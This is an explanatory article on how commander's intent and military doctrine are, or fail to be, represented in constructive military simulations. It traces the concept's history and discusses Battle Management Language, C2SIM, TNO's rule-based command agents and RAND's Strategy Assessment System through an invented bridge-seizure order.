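# Encoding commander's intent and doctrine in AI-run military simulations

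## Intent, doctrine and automated simulation

Armed forces use computer simulations to train headquarters, compare weapons and force designs, and test plans before carrying them out. Software moves the units in these simulations, and in some of them it also makes decisions that a human commander would otherwise make. This software needs orders, and a military order gives both a task and the reason for it. When an order no longer fits what they see, people draw on that reason, on the commander's intent (a statement of what the whole operation is for) and on doctrine (a body of shared principles, procedures and terms). A program has only what its builders or its training data supplied, and the task is much easier to supply than the reason, the intent or the doctrine.

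### What an intent statement contains

*Operational Terms*, the U.S. Army's glossary, uses the joint definition of commander's intent, which all the American services share. Intent is "a clear and concise expression of the purpose of the operation" and of the military end state the commander wants. It should help subordinates achieve that end state "without further orders, even when the operation does not unfold as planned".

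The U.S. Army gives more detail in ADP 6-0, its 2019 manual on mission command, the practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them decide how. Under the manual, an intent statement may include the operation's purpose, key tasks and end state. Key tasks are activities that the force as a whole must perform, such as controlling a piece of terrain. They are not assigned to any particular unit, and subordinates fall back on them when the plan no longer fits the situation. The end state is a set of conditions that should hold when the operation ends, and commanders may describe it by relating their own force to the enemy, the terrain and the civilian population. The statement should be a brief paragraph that soldiers two levels down can remember.

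A mission statement and a commander's intent are easy to confuse because both give a reason. The mission statement gives the reason for the unit's own task, while under ADP 6-0 the intent gives the broader reason, which is how the unit's operation supports the higher commander's plan. A concept of operations describes the method. An older joint definition, reprinted in a National Academies glossary, called it a "general description of actions to be taken in pursuit of mission accomplishment". The method is usually the first part of a plan to be abandoned when the enemy does something unexpected, so Marine Corps University teaches that intent is the most enduring part of the mission. For example, a model phrase published by the Marine Corps Association describes destroying an enemy radar in order to prevent early detection of later air attacks. A unit that finds the radar already wrecked and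 a second one working nearby can tell from the stated purpose that it should destroy the second radar.

Armies define commander's intent differently. The Australian planning glossary on The Forge, a defence education site, defines it as a formal statement that gives clear direction of the commander's intentions, usually within the concept of operations. This definition does not mention purpose or end state, and American doctrine lists the intent and the concept of operations separately. A program that searches for the American headings could therefore miss the intent in a correct Australian order.

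Definitions of this kind don't specify how much freedom an intent gives. In his foreword to the anthology *Mission Command in the 21st Century* (Finney and Klug, 2016), Lieutenant General Robert Brown described intent as a box. The commander's preferred solution is a point in the middle. A subordinate's solution may sit in a corner of the box and still be acceptable, and the distance between the two is risk that the commander takes on. A solution outside the box fails, however well the subordinate executes it. Intent therefore defines a set of acceptable actions without choosing among them, which is awkward for a programmer who wants a single correct answer to check against.

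### From German practice to Field Manual 100-5

The idea of commander's intent came from the Prussian and later the German army, whose officers practised *Auftragstaktik*, roughly "mission-oriented command". Army leaders expected battle to be confused, so they gave up some control to let subordinates act without waiting for orders. The practice depended more on trust between people who knew each other well than on any format for orders.

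The US Army put the term "commander's intent" into Field Manual 100-5, *Operations*, in 1982, and American accounts often date the concept to that year. The Army had centralised its decisions during the 1970s, and the failed hostage rescue in Iran strengthened the case for returning authority to commanders on the spot. Patterson, in *Commander's Intent*, a 1995 monograph for the Army's School of Advanced Military Studies, traced the practice itself to American officers who studied the German victories of 1864 to 1871. One of them, Eben Swift, adapted German order-writing at Fort Leavenworth in the 1890s, and the Field Service Regulations of 1905 already had a paragraph headed "Intentions of the Commanding Officer". Swift would have told subordinates less than later doctrine does. In 1906 he wrote that no subordinate outside the staff need know the commander's future intentions, and Patterson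 dates the Army's argument over how much to tell subordinates from that statement.

Patterson also noticed that these officers liked to illustrate German ideas with examples from the American Civil War. The 2019 manual still does this. It cites, for example, Ulysses Grant's April 1864 letter to William Sherman, in which Grant set out "the work it is desirable to have done" and left the execution to Sherman.

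Officers continued to disagree about what belongs in a statement of commander's intent. Many had learned the formula "purpose, method, end state". A later staff manual, FM 101-5, instead called for the end state and key tasks, with an expanded purpose as an option. In *Commander's Intent and CCIR*, Krueger reports finding defenders and opponents of both versions while observing brigades at a training centre. Removing the method makes sense because it is the part that restricts how subordinates act. Making the purpose optional is harder to defend. ADP 6-0 again lists purpose first, but only as something a statement "may include".

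### Intent statements as officers write them

Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how experienced people make decisions, collected 97 real intent statements. They ranged from 21 to 484 words, and most had between 76 and 200. Many did not follow doctrine in content or structure.

A statement that a brigade commander wrote at the Army's National Training Center in California shows how this happens. It opens with a purpose, which is to protect the corps' rear and the build-up of follow-on forces. Most of the rest is method: one battalion is to infiltrate and secure a numbered hill, another is to fix the enemy's advance guard and destroy it with an enveloping attack, and artillery and mines are to push the enemy into a particular avenue of approach. The commander was proud of writing clear, doctrinal statements. Yet on a literal reading, a battalion that failed at its listed task would also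 have failed the intent, even if the corps' rear was safe. Later in the exercise, one of the battalion commanders asked what his mission really was. The brigade commander, a little irritated, answered that if the battalion got this wrong, the task force behind it would not get through. From that brief spoken answer, the battalion learned who was depending on it and for what, which it needed to know in order to improvise.

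Intent statements can also grow long because commanders copy from their superiors. Observers whose notes the Center for Army Lessons Learned published saw company commanders mirror battalion and brigade statements, and so include matters beyond a company's scope. Human readers do not reliably compensate for such flaws. In one experiment, company commanders often chose actions that did not match their battalion commander's intent. Anyone who plans to feed intent statements to software should expect similar input, with a brief purpose and a much longer description of the method.

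### Doctrine as principle, procedure and vocabulary

Intent belongs to one operation. Doctrine applies to all of them, and the word covers material of very different kinds.

Some doctrine consists of principles. The U.S. Army's *Operations* (2019) sets the foundation on which lower manuals build their tactics, techniques and procedures. The rule that orders should stress results over methods is a principle of this kind. Applying it takes judgement, because some phases of an operation need much tighter control than others. In ADP 6-0's example of an air assault, the flight and landing require exact synchronisation, while the fighting on the ground requires less.

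Procedure is more definite. A program can check, for example, whether an order follows the five-paragraph format (situation, mission, execution, sustainment, command and signal). Vocabulary is more definite still. The U.S. Army's glossary defines "clearing" an area as eliminating all enemy forces within it, and a programmer can turn that almost directly into a test. *FMI 5-0.1* (2008), an interim Army manual, had separate tables for verbs that name tasks and verbs that name purposes.

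In its notes, the Department of Defense's *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2021) instructs contributors to describe what a term is and to leave out how or why anyone uses it. A simulation that contained all of the dictionary's more than 2,500 terms could therefore check whether a unit had cleared a village, but it would have no basis for deciding whether the village was worth clearing.

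Doctrine also leaves room for exceptions. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Home* describes joint doctrine as official advice and adds that "the judgment of the commander is paramount in all situations". Software that applies doctrine without exception is therefore stricter than doctrine. It may also be out of date, because rules that a programmer took from an earlier edition will not include later changes. According to ExecutiveGov's 2026 report *Army Updating Doctrine Development Strategy to Keep Pace With Drone Threats*, the Army is speeding up the revision of its tactics, techniques and procedures, and has already added imperatives about constant observation and about using sensors or small unmanned platforms to make first contact with the enemy.

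### What a constructive simulation does

Military users classify simulations by which parts are real. Live simulations use real soldiers and equipment in the field, and virtual simulations use real people in simulated vehicles. In a constructive simulation, the soldiers and equipment exist only in the model, although real people may give the orders.

The program advances a clock, either in fixed steps or by jumping to the next scheduled event. It moves each unit along its route at a speed that depends on the terrain and on damage. It then works out which units can detect one another, using distance, line of sight and type of sensor, and lets those with a target in range fire. A detailed model resolves single shots. If a shot hits with probability 0.6 and a hit destroys the target with probability 0.5, a random draw removes the target three times in ten. A coarser model subtracts losses from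 whole formations by formula. The classic formula, from the engineer Frederick Lanchester, makes each side's losses proportional to the number of opponents firing at it:

dB/dt = −rR  and  dR/dt = −bB

B and R are the strengths of the Blue and Red forces, r is the rate at which one Red element destroys Blue elements, and b is the rate at which one Blue element destroys Red elements. The program then updates fuel, ammunition, damage and reports, and advances the clock.

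No term in this cycle represents purpose. The simulation computes the same movement, detection and losses whether a unit attacks a hill to protect a crossing or for no reason. Purpose can affect the results only through decisions. The scenario's author makes some of these before the run by setting objectives, routes and timings. Others are small reactions built into the units, such as returning fire or driving round an obstacle. Decisions to change an order that no longer fits the situation fall between these two kinds. They may be made by a person at a terminal or by a command agent, which is software that makes a commander's decisions inside the simulation. In a simple model nobody makes them, and the units carry on with the original order.

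How much this matters depends on how the simulation is used. In training, the simulation exercises a human headquarters. Operators commonly sit between the staff and the simulation, typing in the staff's orders, and they will notice a company that has stopped for no good reason and move it. In analysis, a team may run the same battle hundreds of times with different random draws to compare two tanks or two force structures. The team avoids human intervention because it would make the runs hard to compare, so whatever the command agent lacks is missing from every run. Planning staffs want to compare candidate plans, or courses of action, within hours, starting from the current situation, and they may need to represent intent that their commander wrote that morning. A constructive simulation can also calculate the results of players' moves in a wargame, a contest between sides whose decisions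 shape events.

### The bridge order

The following order is invented. It is small enough that a reader can compare what a rule-based system, a planner, a learning agent and a language model each do with it.

> Company A seizes the road bridge by 06:00 so that the brigade can cross the river. At the end of the operation the brigade holds the far bank.

The task is to seize the bridge by 06:00. The purpose is to let the brigade cross, and the end state is the brigade holding the far bank. A full intent statement would also explain why the division wants the far bank, but the bridge order omits this for simplicity. A programmer could express the task as a test that passes if, at some moment before 06:00, a platoon of Company A is within 100 metres of the bridge and no enemy unit is.

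Two events then upset the plan. In the first, the enemy destroys the bridge before Company A arrives, but there is a ford 5 km to the north. In the second, the bridge is captured early and without a fight, while an enemy force moves towards the crossing area.

| Event | Task: seize the bridge by 06:00 | Purpose: the brigade can cross | End state: the brigade holds the far bank |
|---|---|---|---|
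| Bridge destroyed, ford 5 km north | No longer possible | Possible if the ford is usable | Still within reach |
| Bridge taken early, enemy approaching | Complete | In danger | In danger |

With the bridge destroyed, Company A cannot carry out any of its instructions. It could halt and report failure, or go on to the ruins because the order names that place. The programmed test might even record the second choice as a success, because if the model stores the bridge as a pair of coordinates, a platoon can still stand within 100 metres of them. Going to the ford would better serve the order's purpose, but the ford may be too deep for the brigade's vehicles, and walking the 5 km takes more than an hour. Company A might also run into a neighbouring unit on the way. Moshe Dayan, who commanded the Israeli army in the Sinai campaign of 1956, gave his brigades an objective, an axis of advance and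 great independence, and afterwards blamed their failure to coordinate on the lack of a controlling hand. In ADP 6-0, the U.S. Army asks subordinates to consider, before departing from the plan, whether the benefit outweighs the risk of desynchronising the operation and whether the action furthers the higher commander's intent. They should report first if time permits. If they are in doubt and the opportunity is about to pass, they should act, provided they stay within the intent. A sensible company commander would probably send a patrol to check the ford, tell the brigade, and start moving.

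The early capture is harder for software to notice because nothing has gone wrong with the task. The test comes out true, perhaps an hour early, and a simulated company with no further orders stays where it is while the enemy closes on the brigade's planned crossing site. General Christopher LaNeve makes the same point about whole campaigns in his foreword to the U.S. Army's *How the Army Fights* (2026): "Tactical success alone is not enough". Under ADP 6-0, a human commander in this position must use initiative, because a threat has appeared that the orders do not cover. The intent also leaves several options open here. Company A could block the enemy's approach with two platoons and keep one at the bridge, or hold the bridge with the whole company and urge the brigade to cross at once. Sending the whole company forward and leaving the bridge unguarded would be a poor choice given the purpose,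 because the brigade still needs the bridge to cross.

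## Languages for orders that a simulation can read

A simulated company can act on the bridge order only after someone has put it into a form the program can process. For a long time, operators did this by hand. NATO's order format helped a little because a program could find the five standard paragraphs, but the paragraph that assigns the tasks was ordinary prose.

In *Extensible Battle Management Language (XBML)*, Hieb, Tolk and colleagues (2004) described the US Army's working language as a vocabulary drawn from task lists and manuals, with many overlapping definitions and no clear rules of grammar or meaning. Officers fill the gaps from experience. For instance, the bridge order doesn't explicitly require Company A to stay on the bridge until the brigade is across, but most officers would assume it. Simulations of the time could not infer this, and language models that read free-text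 orders were still many years away.

The Army's answer was Battle Management Language (BML), a formal language for orders and reports that people, command systems, simulations and future robots could all use. *BML Papers and Presentations*, a list kept by George Mason University's C4I Center, dates the original concept paper to 2001. *Developing a Coalition Battle Management Language to facilitate Interoperability* (Tolk, Hieb and colleagues, 2005) mentions a first Army standard in 1999. BML sorted doctrinal terms by who, what, when, where and why. In late 2002 and early 2003, its developers demonstrated a prototype with a real brigade order from the National Training Center. The prototype linked a planned Army command system to a simulation of individual soldiers and vehicles.

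BML's developers liked to call it a "digitized commander's intent", which is misleading. In a footnote, Tolk and colleagues explain that the phrase covers everything an executing system needs in order to understand what a commander wants, including ordinary orders. They expected the actual commander's intent paragraph to remain free text. This followed one of BML's four founding principles, that the language must not constrain the full expression of the commander's intent, but it meant that a simulation could not read the paragraph.

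The five questions also needed more detail than they first seemed to. In *Conceptual Requirements for Command and Control Languages*, Tolk, Blais and colleagues (2009) point out that "where" could mean the unit's location or the location of the action. The right amount of detail under "what" depends on who receives the order. A staff that can plan for itself needs only the name of a task, while a robot without planning software may need every movement spelled out.

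### The grammar of Schade and Hieb

Ulrich Schade, of the German research institute FGAN-FKIE, and Michael Hieb turned the five questions into the Command and Control Lexical Grammar, which cuts an order into labelled parts. A rule such as "Order → Task Where When" divides "advance to area Alpha as soon as possible" into three parts. A simulation can then match "advance" to its movement routine and "to area Alpha" to the destination.

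This example comes from de Reus, de Krom and colleagues. *BML-enabling national C2 systems for coupling to Simulation* uses it to settle a dispute over which type of grammar to use. Rules like this one require a context-free grammar, but others in the field had defended a regular grammar, a simpler type that processes an order one word at a time. A regular grammar can accept the same sentence, but its intermediate pieces, such as "whatever follows the word *to*", don't correspond to any routine in a simulation.

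The top rule covers the execution paragraph of an order:

> S → CI OB\* C_Sp\* C_T\*

CI is the command intent, OB a basic order to one unit, C_Sp a piece of spatial coordination and C_T a piece of temporal coordination. The asterisk means "any number of these". Each basic order then has this form, with optional elements in brackets:

> OB → Verb Tasker Taskee (Affected | Action) Where Start-When (End-When) Why Label (Mod)\*

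| Element | What it records | In the bridge order |
|---|---|---|
| Verb | The task, from a list in NATO's shared data model | Seize |
| Tasker | Who gives the order | Not stated |
| Taskee | The unit that carries it out | Company A |
| Affected or Action | The person, thing or other task that the task acts on | The road bridge |
| Where | A location or a route | The crossing site |
| Start-When, End-When | When the task starts and finishes | Start not stated; finish by 06:00 |
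| Why | The reason for the task | So that the brigade can cross |
| Label | A unique name for this task | Not stated |
| Mod | Anything else, such as formation or speed | None |

The verb determines which elements an order must have, so each verb has its own rule. An "advance" order specifies a route but no affected party. A "defend" order specifies a location and an opponent, and an "assist" order specifies the other unit's task to be assisted. A "rest" order must have an end time, which is optional for the other verbs.

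With a rule for "seize" modelled on the one for "defend", and with simplified keywords, the bridge order and the brigade's own task could look like this:

```
seize  BATTALION_1  COMPANY_A  BRIDGE_1  at CROSSING_SITE
       start at 04:00  end before 06:00
       in-order-to enable task_2    task_1;

cross  DIVISION_1  BRIGADE_1
       from NEAR_BANK to FAR_BANK via BRIDGE_1
       start after task_1
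       in-order-to achieve end_state    task_2;
```

The prose order left out the battalion, the division, the 04:00 start and the brigade's route. They had to be added because the grammar requires a tasker and a start time for every task, and a movement needs a route. This is a benefit of a formal language, since a staff officer discovers a missing start time while writing the order rather than during the run.

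### What the "why" can hold

In the simplest case, the Why element holds a name or phrase, such as "enable crossing". A simulation can store the phrase, display it to an operator and write it to a log. Its movement and combat routines do not use the phrase, so an error in it would not change the outcome of the battle.

When an order links to another task, as the first order above does, the program can look up task_2 and find that the brigade's crossing depends on Company A. If Company A fails, the program can warn the brigade, and if the division cancels the crossing, it can tell Company A that its attack no longer has a purpose. A programmer still has to write rules for both cases. The link also doesn't record how the bridge helps the brigade cross, so the program can't infer what else would help.

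Links of this kind are easy to confuse with timing links such as "start after task_1", which simulations handle routinely. A timing link sets only the order of two tasks, and neither has to serve the other. For example, a planner might delay the crossing only because both units need the same road.

The Why can also point to a desired state, such as "Brigade 1 holds the far bank". The grammar's rules for reports already have a form for stating a unit's location and condition, and an author could use much the same form for a state the commander wants. The simulation can then compare this state with its own data at any time. Of the three, only this one gives a program a test of success separate from the task. But a simulation without planning software can only report that the state does not hold, and can't plan how to bring it about.

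Simulators can execute an order that doesn't state its purpose. De Reus and colleagues give a sample order for a Dutch brigade to advance along a route called Duck. They leave out the Why to keep the example clear, and the order still contains everything the simulated movement needs.

### Command intent as a part of the grammar

The Why gives the reason for a single task. Intent for the whole operation goes in the CI element, which comes first in the grammar's top rule. Hieb and Schade (2007) proposed rules for filling this element in *Formalizing command intent through development of a command and control grammar*. They divided command intent into an end state, key tasks and an expanded purpose, the same three parts as in the Army's staff manual FM 101-5.

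They also argued that a shared data model could not express a commander's goals and concept of operations, but that a grammar could if it followed the linguistic principles of completeness and coherence. Roughly, an order is complete if it has every element that its verb requires, and coherent if it has none that the verb cannot take. For example, "advance" without a route is incomplete. These principles test only an order's form, so an order to seize a bridge for a purpose that makes no military sense could still satisfy both.

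In the bridge order, the crossing could be a key task for the whole force, but nothing in the order fits under expanded purpose. Even the end state must be defined more precisely before a program can test it, because "holds the far bank" could mean that the brigade has units on the bank, that no enemy remains there, or that the brigade is strong enough to stay.

Tolk and colleagues saw the same difficulty in 2009. One simulation might measure success in a breakthrough battle by the forces left in the objective area and another by the ratio of combat power at the end. The two could give different winners even if both used a properly defined term for success. The sender therefore has to transmit the formula along with the term, and soldiers should define the formula. This applies to conditions as well as goals. "The logistical situation is sufficient to enable the attack" has to become an amount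 of fuel and ammunition, which depends on the terrain, the weather and the enemy.

The same paper separates objectives a unit should accomplish from outcomes it should avoid. The order "March from A to B avoiding area C" combines the two, as do many real measures of success. In earlier German experiments on defence, with more than 70,000 simulation runs to evaluate, analysts counted both the enemy units disabled and those that broke through. Human readers hardly notice the distinction, but Tolk and colleagues argue that it has significant implications for a machine, and that a restriction such as "do not cross phase line Alpha" has to be sent explicitly as a "negative task".

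The two kinds of objective also need different tests. A program can stop checking "seize the bridge" once the bridge is taken, but it has to keep checking "no enemy within 2 km of the crossing site" until the brigade is across. If the bridge order had included that second condition, the simulation would have detected the approaching enemy in the early-capture case, even though Company A had completed its task. However, the order's author would have had to anticipate the danger, and intent statements exist largely to cover dangers that nobody anticipated.

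### TNO's reasoning agents

In 2008 researchers at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, and their partners connected BML to command agents that reason about goals, so that simulated units could act on formal orders. In *Using a Command and Control Language to Simulate Operations*, Borgers, Spaans and colleagues gave every unit in a small force its own agent. They wrote the agents in 2APL, a language in which a programmer states an agent's beliefs, goals and rules for choosing plans. A rule names a goal, a condition and a plan. For example, if the goal is to defend a building and the unit is not near it, the agent adopts the goal of advancing to it. Once the unit is near, a second rule makes it hold the position.

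The setup had eight units and nine agents. The ninth agent did no reasoning and only translated between BML and Kibowi, a simulator the Dutch army used to train staffs. In the scenario, a company commander orders a reconnaissance section to explore the western part of the area without getting into a fight. When the section sees an enemy vehicle, it stops and reports. The company's agent either reroutes the section or calls for fire, and a fire support agent then chooses between mortars and howitzers. If the fire destroys or immobilises the enemy, the section moves on.

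The agents completed this scenario with no human operators and no messages other than BML. In some runs the enemy reacted too quickly, and the section had to fight and usually lost. The agents did not depend on exact locations, so the enemy could appear in different places. If a unit lacked the capability for a task, a repair rule replaced the failed plan with a message declining the order.

The team wrote the rules for all of this behaviour by hand. NATO's data model has a word for reconnaissance but doesn't specify how a unit should carry it out, and its definitions are in English. As Borgers and colleagues put it, "our agents understand neither English nor doctrine". The company's agent had 11 rules for choosing plans, in addition to 14 general rules that every agent inherited. The team expected to reuse much of this but had not yet tested whether it could. It reported that producing sensible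 behaviour took considerable effort from programmers and military experts.

The purpose of the orders had little effect on the result. The translating agent's rule for "move" ends with a Why, as the grammar requires, but the description of what then happens in Kibowi mentions only the destination and the reports to send back. In the sample code, the goal of defending a building includes a target, a place and a time, but no reason. Borgers and colleagues expected a formal language to let agents match a commander's intent more exactly. Their scenario couldn't show this, because the rules already covered its only surprise, meeting an enemy.

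They also left terrain out of most decisions, because using it would have meant connecting every agent to the simulator's terrain database. An agent like this commanding Company A would have no data showing that there was a ford.

### NATO's trials and the C2SIM standard

While TNO worked on agents, NATO wanted to know whether different countries' systems could exchange such orders. In May 2007 an American project passed orders from ground, air and maritime command systems through one web service to two linked copies of a simulation. Later that year the NATO group MSG-048 used the same language at a conference in Orlando to connect American, Norwegian and Dutch command systems to a French and a Spanish simulator.

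Only the American command system could already produce BML. The Dutch one stored a plan as a five-paragraph text document with a map overlay. De Reus and colleagues report that the plan contained the necessary information, but that no program could extract it reliably. The group therefore attached a German editor to the Dutch and Norwegian systems. A user builds an order from drop-down menus and a map, and the editor converts it into tagged data. This moved the work of translation from the simulation's operator to the person who writes the order and knows what it means.

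The trial used only the grammar's rules for tasking units. The rules for command intent already existed, and de Reus and colleagues considered them necessary if a simulation was to help commanders decide between plans. The group left them out because it only wanted to command simulated units. The Norwegian system could display positions, boundaries and actions such as "defend", but not timings or the relations between units and tasks. An officer would see on the screen that Company A was to seize a bridge and that a brigade was to cross a river, but not that one depended on the other.

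The Simulation Interoperability Standards Organization (SISO) issued a coalition version of BML in 2014. It then replaced both that version and a separate standard for describing starting scenarios with C2SIM (Command and Control Systems – Simulation Systems Interoperation). TNO's *C2SIM Specification* lists two documents from 2020, the core standard and an extension for land operations. They define a shared vocabulary as an ontology, a formal description of concepts and their relations. Software generates the message format from this ontology. According to TNO's *C2SIM Server*, the messages carry starting data, orders, requests and reports, and the core standard also covers robotic systems.

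Engineers have continued to use and revise C2SIM. OpenC2SIM's *Welcome to the C2SIM Project Home* offers a version 1.0.1 schema, along with trial schemas and software for the 2023 and 2024 rounds of CWIX, NATO's yearly interoperability exercise. Interfaces exist for the simulations VR-Forces and VBS3 and for the command system SitaWare. TNO has built a successor to the original George Mason server.

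Neither TNO nor OpenC2SIM lists a structured form for commander's intent among the standard's features, and their descriptions don't make clear whether intent is sent as data that a program can test or as text for a person to read. Either way, the standard specifies what systems exchange, not what they do with it. At CWIX in 2019, the US Army's Redstone Test Center used a draft of C2SIM to control OneSAF, an Army simulation, from real command devices. *Lessons Learned Implementing the C2SIM Standard* reports that the resulting behaviour was very limited. The team had to hard-code many of the inputs that OneSAF needed, so users could not change them from the device. It recommended adding more fields to the message format. Those inputs were for ordinary behaviours, which are much easier to specify than a purpose.

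Tolk and colleagues had described this limit in 2009. They wrote that an order language cannot dictate how the receiving system carries out a plan, so analysts should judge results by what that system's logic does, not by what the message meant. As a partial remedy, they suggested accompanying the order with a table that lists which task to perform when a given event interrupts another task.

### The bridge order after perfect parsing

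Suppose a simulation parses both lines of the formal bridge order without error, and its command agents resemble TNO's. The enemy then destroys the bridge. If the simulation stores the bridge only as coordinates, Company A reaches them and reports success, and the brigade sets off on a route that crosses the missing bridge. If it stores the bridge as an object that can be damaged, the seizure fails, and Company A's agent reports this or declines the order. The brigade then waits indefinitely, because its start depends on task_1.

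The Why of task_1 points to the crossing, but the crossing's route also names the bridge, so a program that follows the link reaches a second impossible task. Only the end state doesn't mention the bridge. To get from the end state to the ford, the program would need to know three things that neither line of the order contains: that brigades can sometimes cross rivers at fords, that there is a ford 5 km to the north, and that Company A may scout it without a new order.

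The early capture goes better at first because the brigade's start depends on task_1, not the clock, so the brigade can begin to cross as soon as it is ready. But Company A has finished its task and has no other goal. When the approaching enemy comes within the company's observation range, the company's agent sends the battalion a correctly formatted report of a hostile unit and its position. Company A then stays where it is, unless a programmer has given one of the agents a rule for responding to such a report.

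## Doctrine as decision rules and adaptive war plans

The company agent in TNO's experiment followed 25 hand-written rules, which were enough for one reconnaissance mission. More than twenty years earlier, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, set out to write thousands of such rules to automate a simulated war between the United States and the Soviet Union. In the RAND Strategy Assessment System (RSAS), programs played the roles of the political leaders and theatre commanders on both sides.

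*Automated War Gaming* (Shukiar, 1985) traces the project to a 1978 complaint by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon. The board found that American strategic analysis relied on wargames with human teams and on computer models, which had opposite faults. The wargames were rich in context, but nobody could fairly replay one with a single decision changed, because the players remembered the first game. Computer models could repeat a battle exactly, but analysts could not use them to explore what a more cautious Soviet leadership would have done.

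The first Red Agent, which RAND demonstrated in January 1981, described any situation as a point in a space of fifteen dimensions, such as the location and level of the conflict. The programmers had prescribed actions for a small number of points, and the agent took the action prescribed for the nearest one. It had no readable rules, and Davis (1984), in *Rand's Experience in Applying Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Strategic-Level Military-Political War Gaming*, calls it essentially a black box, though its decisions looked plausible. A separate agent for third countries, also demonstrated in 1981, already used rules written in an English-like language called ROSIE. RAND later wrote if-then rules for Red and Blue as well, in ABEL, a much faster language that was still close enough to English for a military specialist to read and dispute.

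### Agents, command levels and objectives

The finished design had three decision-making agents. Red represented the Soviet Union, Blue represented the United States and its NATO commands, and Green, which RAND at first called the Scenario Agent, represented everyone else. *The Rand Strategy Assessment Center* (Davis and Winnefeld, 1983) says Green decided whether a country would ask for help, commit its own forces or let a superpower use its bases. A separate simulation, CAMPAIGN, moved the forces and calculated the results of the fighting.

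The agents exchanged information only through a shared store of data, and Red had no access to Blue's entries, so it had to act on its own picture of Blue, which could be wrong. RAND wanted the simulation to include such mistakes because they can cause wars to escalate, but in 1985 the rules for perception and learning were still largely unwritten.

*Representing Operational Strategies and Command-Control in the RAND Strategy Assessment System (RSAS)* (Davis and Howe, 1990) sets out four levels of objectives and strategies. The RSAS covered the lower three.

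| Level | Objectives | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term grand strategy | National interests, values and goals | Foreign, economic and military policy |
| Grand strategy for the war | War aims and terms of settlement | War concept, limits on escalation, priorities among theatres |
| Theatre strategy | War aims for the theatre | A flexible war plan with ranked objectives |
| Operational strategy | Objectives for one phase of the war in that theatre | Scheme of manoeuvre, phasing, constraints |

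Each row gives the reason for the one below it, much as a higher commander's intent gives the reason for a subordinate's mission. The software did most of this reasoning at the top, in a "national command level" that represented a president or the Soviet leadership. This level assessed the war, set objectives, and picked a strategy and a ready-made plan to match. It could test the plan by saving the state of the world, running the simulation forward against its assumed opponent, and then restoring the saved state. If the plan failed, the program tried another strategy, then other objectives, and finally a different level of escalation.

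The theatre commands below received much less. A model of AFCENT, NATO's command for central Europe, got only authorisations, constraints and parameters. It might be allowed to fall back in some sectors, but no further than a certain river. The model had this limit without the war aims, from which a human commander could work out why the river mattered.

### A war plan as a program

RAND called its theatre plans analytic war plans. Each plan consists of phases, typically deterrence, combat and termination. Each phase contains moves, such as a limited mobilisation followed by a full one, and each move contains packages of orders for air, ground and naval forces. The package for Reforger, the American reinforcement of Europe, lists the units to send and the fighting positions they should occupy. The simplest plans do little more than enforce a time-phased force deployment list, a schedule of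 which units go where and when, and adjust for delays. Analysts kept a library of reusable packages, including ones for falling back, covering for a missing ally and dispersing nuclear weapons, and these packages contained much of what a staff officer would recognise as doctrine.

Some of RAND's team had wanted a program that searched for the best strategy, as a chess program searches for a move. Davis and Howe say that neither the technology nor the team's ideas were strong enough to do this without sacrificing a great deal of military content. A stored plan could use the expertise officers already had.

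Davis and Howe give part of an AFCENT plan for the deterrence phase, between the discovery of an enemy mobilisation and the first shots. Whenever the plan becomes active, it runs through a series of tests:

1. If the day for starting deployment has come and higher command has authorised it, issue the deployment package.
2. If the expected first day of war is more than a day past, notify higher command.
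3. If deployment began more than five days ago, war is still more than five days off and nobody has started the border barrier, order it.
4. If Warsaw Pact forces are near Austria and Austria has asked for support, send the support unless it has already gone.
5. If war has started, end this phase and begin the defence phase. Otherwise pause until the next move.

Shukiar explains how the pause works with a Soviet plan for deploying forces in the same theatre. The simulated clock stops while any agent is making decisions, so no unit has moved yet when the plan issues its deployment orders. The plan then specifies an event to wait for (the end of the deployment) and a deadline, and "sleeps", in RAND's term. CAMPAIGN restarts the clock and begins to move the units.

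Three things can wake the plan. If the deployment is complete, the plan leaves its waiting loop and can go on to combat once its superior approves. If the deadline has passed, it notifies the superior and recommends an extension. If something has happened that the plan's author did not anticipate, a separate RAND mechanism handles it.

### Adaptation and bounds

Some changes of plan come at a predictable point. An invader, for example, can expect to decide at the end of the first phase whether to attempt a more ambitious second one. Davis and Howe call this a scheduled adaptation, and the plan's author can put a branch at that point. The author can foresee other changes but not when they will come. A NATO commander had to be ready for nuclear weapons to be used on the first day of a war or not at all. A branch at a fixed point cannot handle this kind of unscheduled adaptation, so the program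 has to keep checking whether one is needed.

Writing these decision rules was by far the most complex part of representing command. An analyst had to choose a trigger, such as the enemy's rate of advance, and then establish what a real commander would know about it and when. The program had to receive the same information at the same time, because a rule that used the simulation's true data would react to events before any headquarters had heard of them. The analyst could then write the decision itself as a chain of if-then-else statements or a table.

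Bounds are the conditions that show a plan may be failing or overtaken by events. Shukiar distinguishes them from wake-up rules, which detect events the plan expects, such as the capture of an intermediate objective. A bound detects events that contradict the plan's premises, such as the enemy's use of nuclear weapons against a plan for conventional war. Davis and Howe list the general types:

- actual or imminent escalation
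- trouble in either side's alliance
- excessive casualties or loss of ground
- serious delay
- success that opens new opportunities
- signs of an enemy strategy that calls for actions nobody has planned or authorised
- warning of a nuclear attack

The higher commands set many of the bounds, but the theatre plan tests them and reports upwards, because a theatre commander would usually notice the trouble first. Each report contains a reason and a recommendation, chosen as a pair from a fixed set. A higher command, whether a program or a person, can then respond in four ways. It can do nothing, in which case the theatre plan continues with its existing resources. It can authorise a contingent action within the existing plan. It can act with forces it controls itself, either alongside the contingent action or instead of it. Or it can order a new strategy, which means loading a different war plan.

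The new plan has to start from wherever the old one left the forces. Davis and Howe give the example of a commander who has begun fighting at the border and is suddenly told to defend on the Rhine. Troops, supplies and civilians would have to move back before the new plan's first position was in place.

A bound comes closer to commander's intent than anything in the order languages, because it can show that a plan is in trouble even while every unit is carrying out its orders. But it contains only its author's guess at which measurable facts would reveal the trouble. The U.S. Army's ADP 6-0 tells a subordinate who cannot wait for an answer to act within the intent, whereas an RSAS theatre plan carried on as before if its superior did nothing. The plan had room for initiative only where somebody had authorised a specific option in advance.

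### Modelling Ivan

Red's war plans also had to reflect the Soviet way of fighting. Analysts expressed it through choices such as the number of main attack sectors, the share of forces in reserve and the balance between surprise and preparation. In one illustrative plan, a Red force with an overall advantage of only 1.5 to 1 concentrates most of its strength in a few sectors, breaks through and encircles the defenders.

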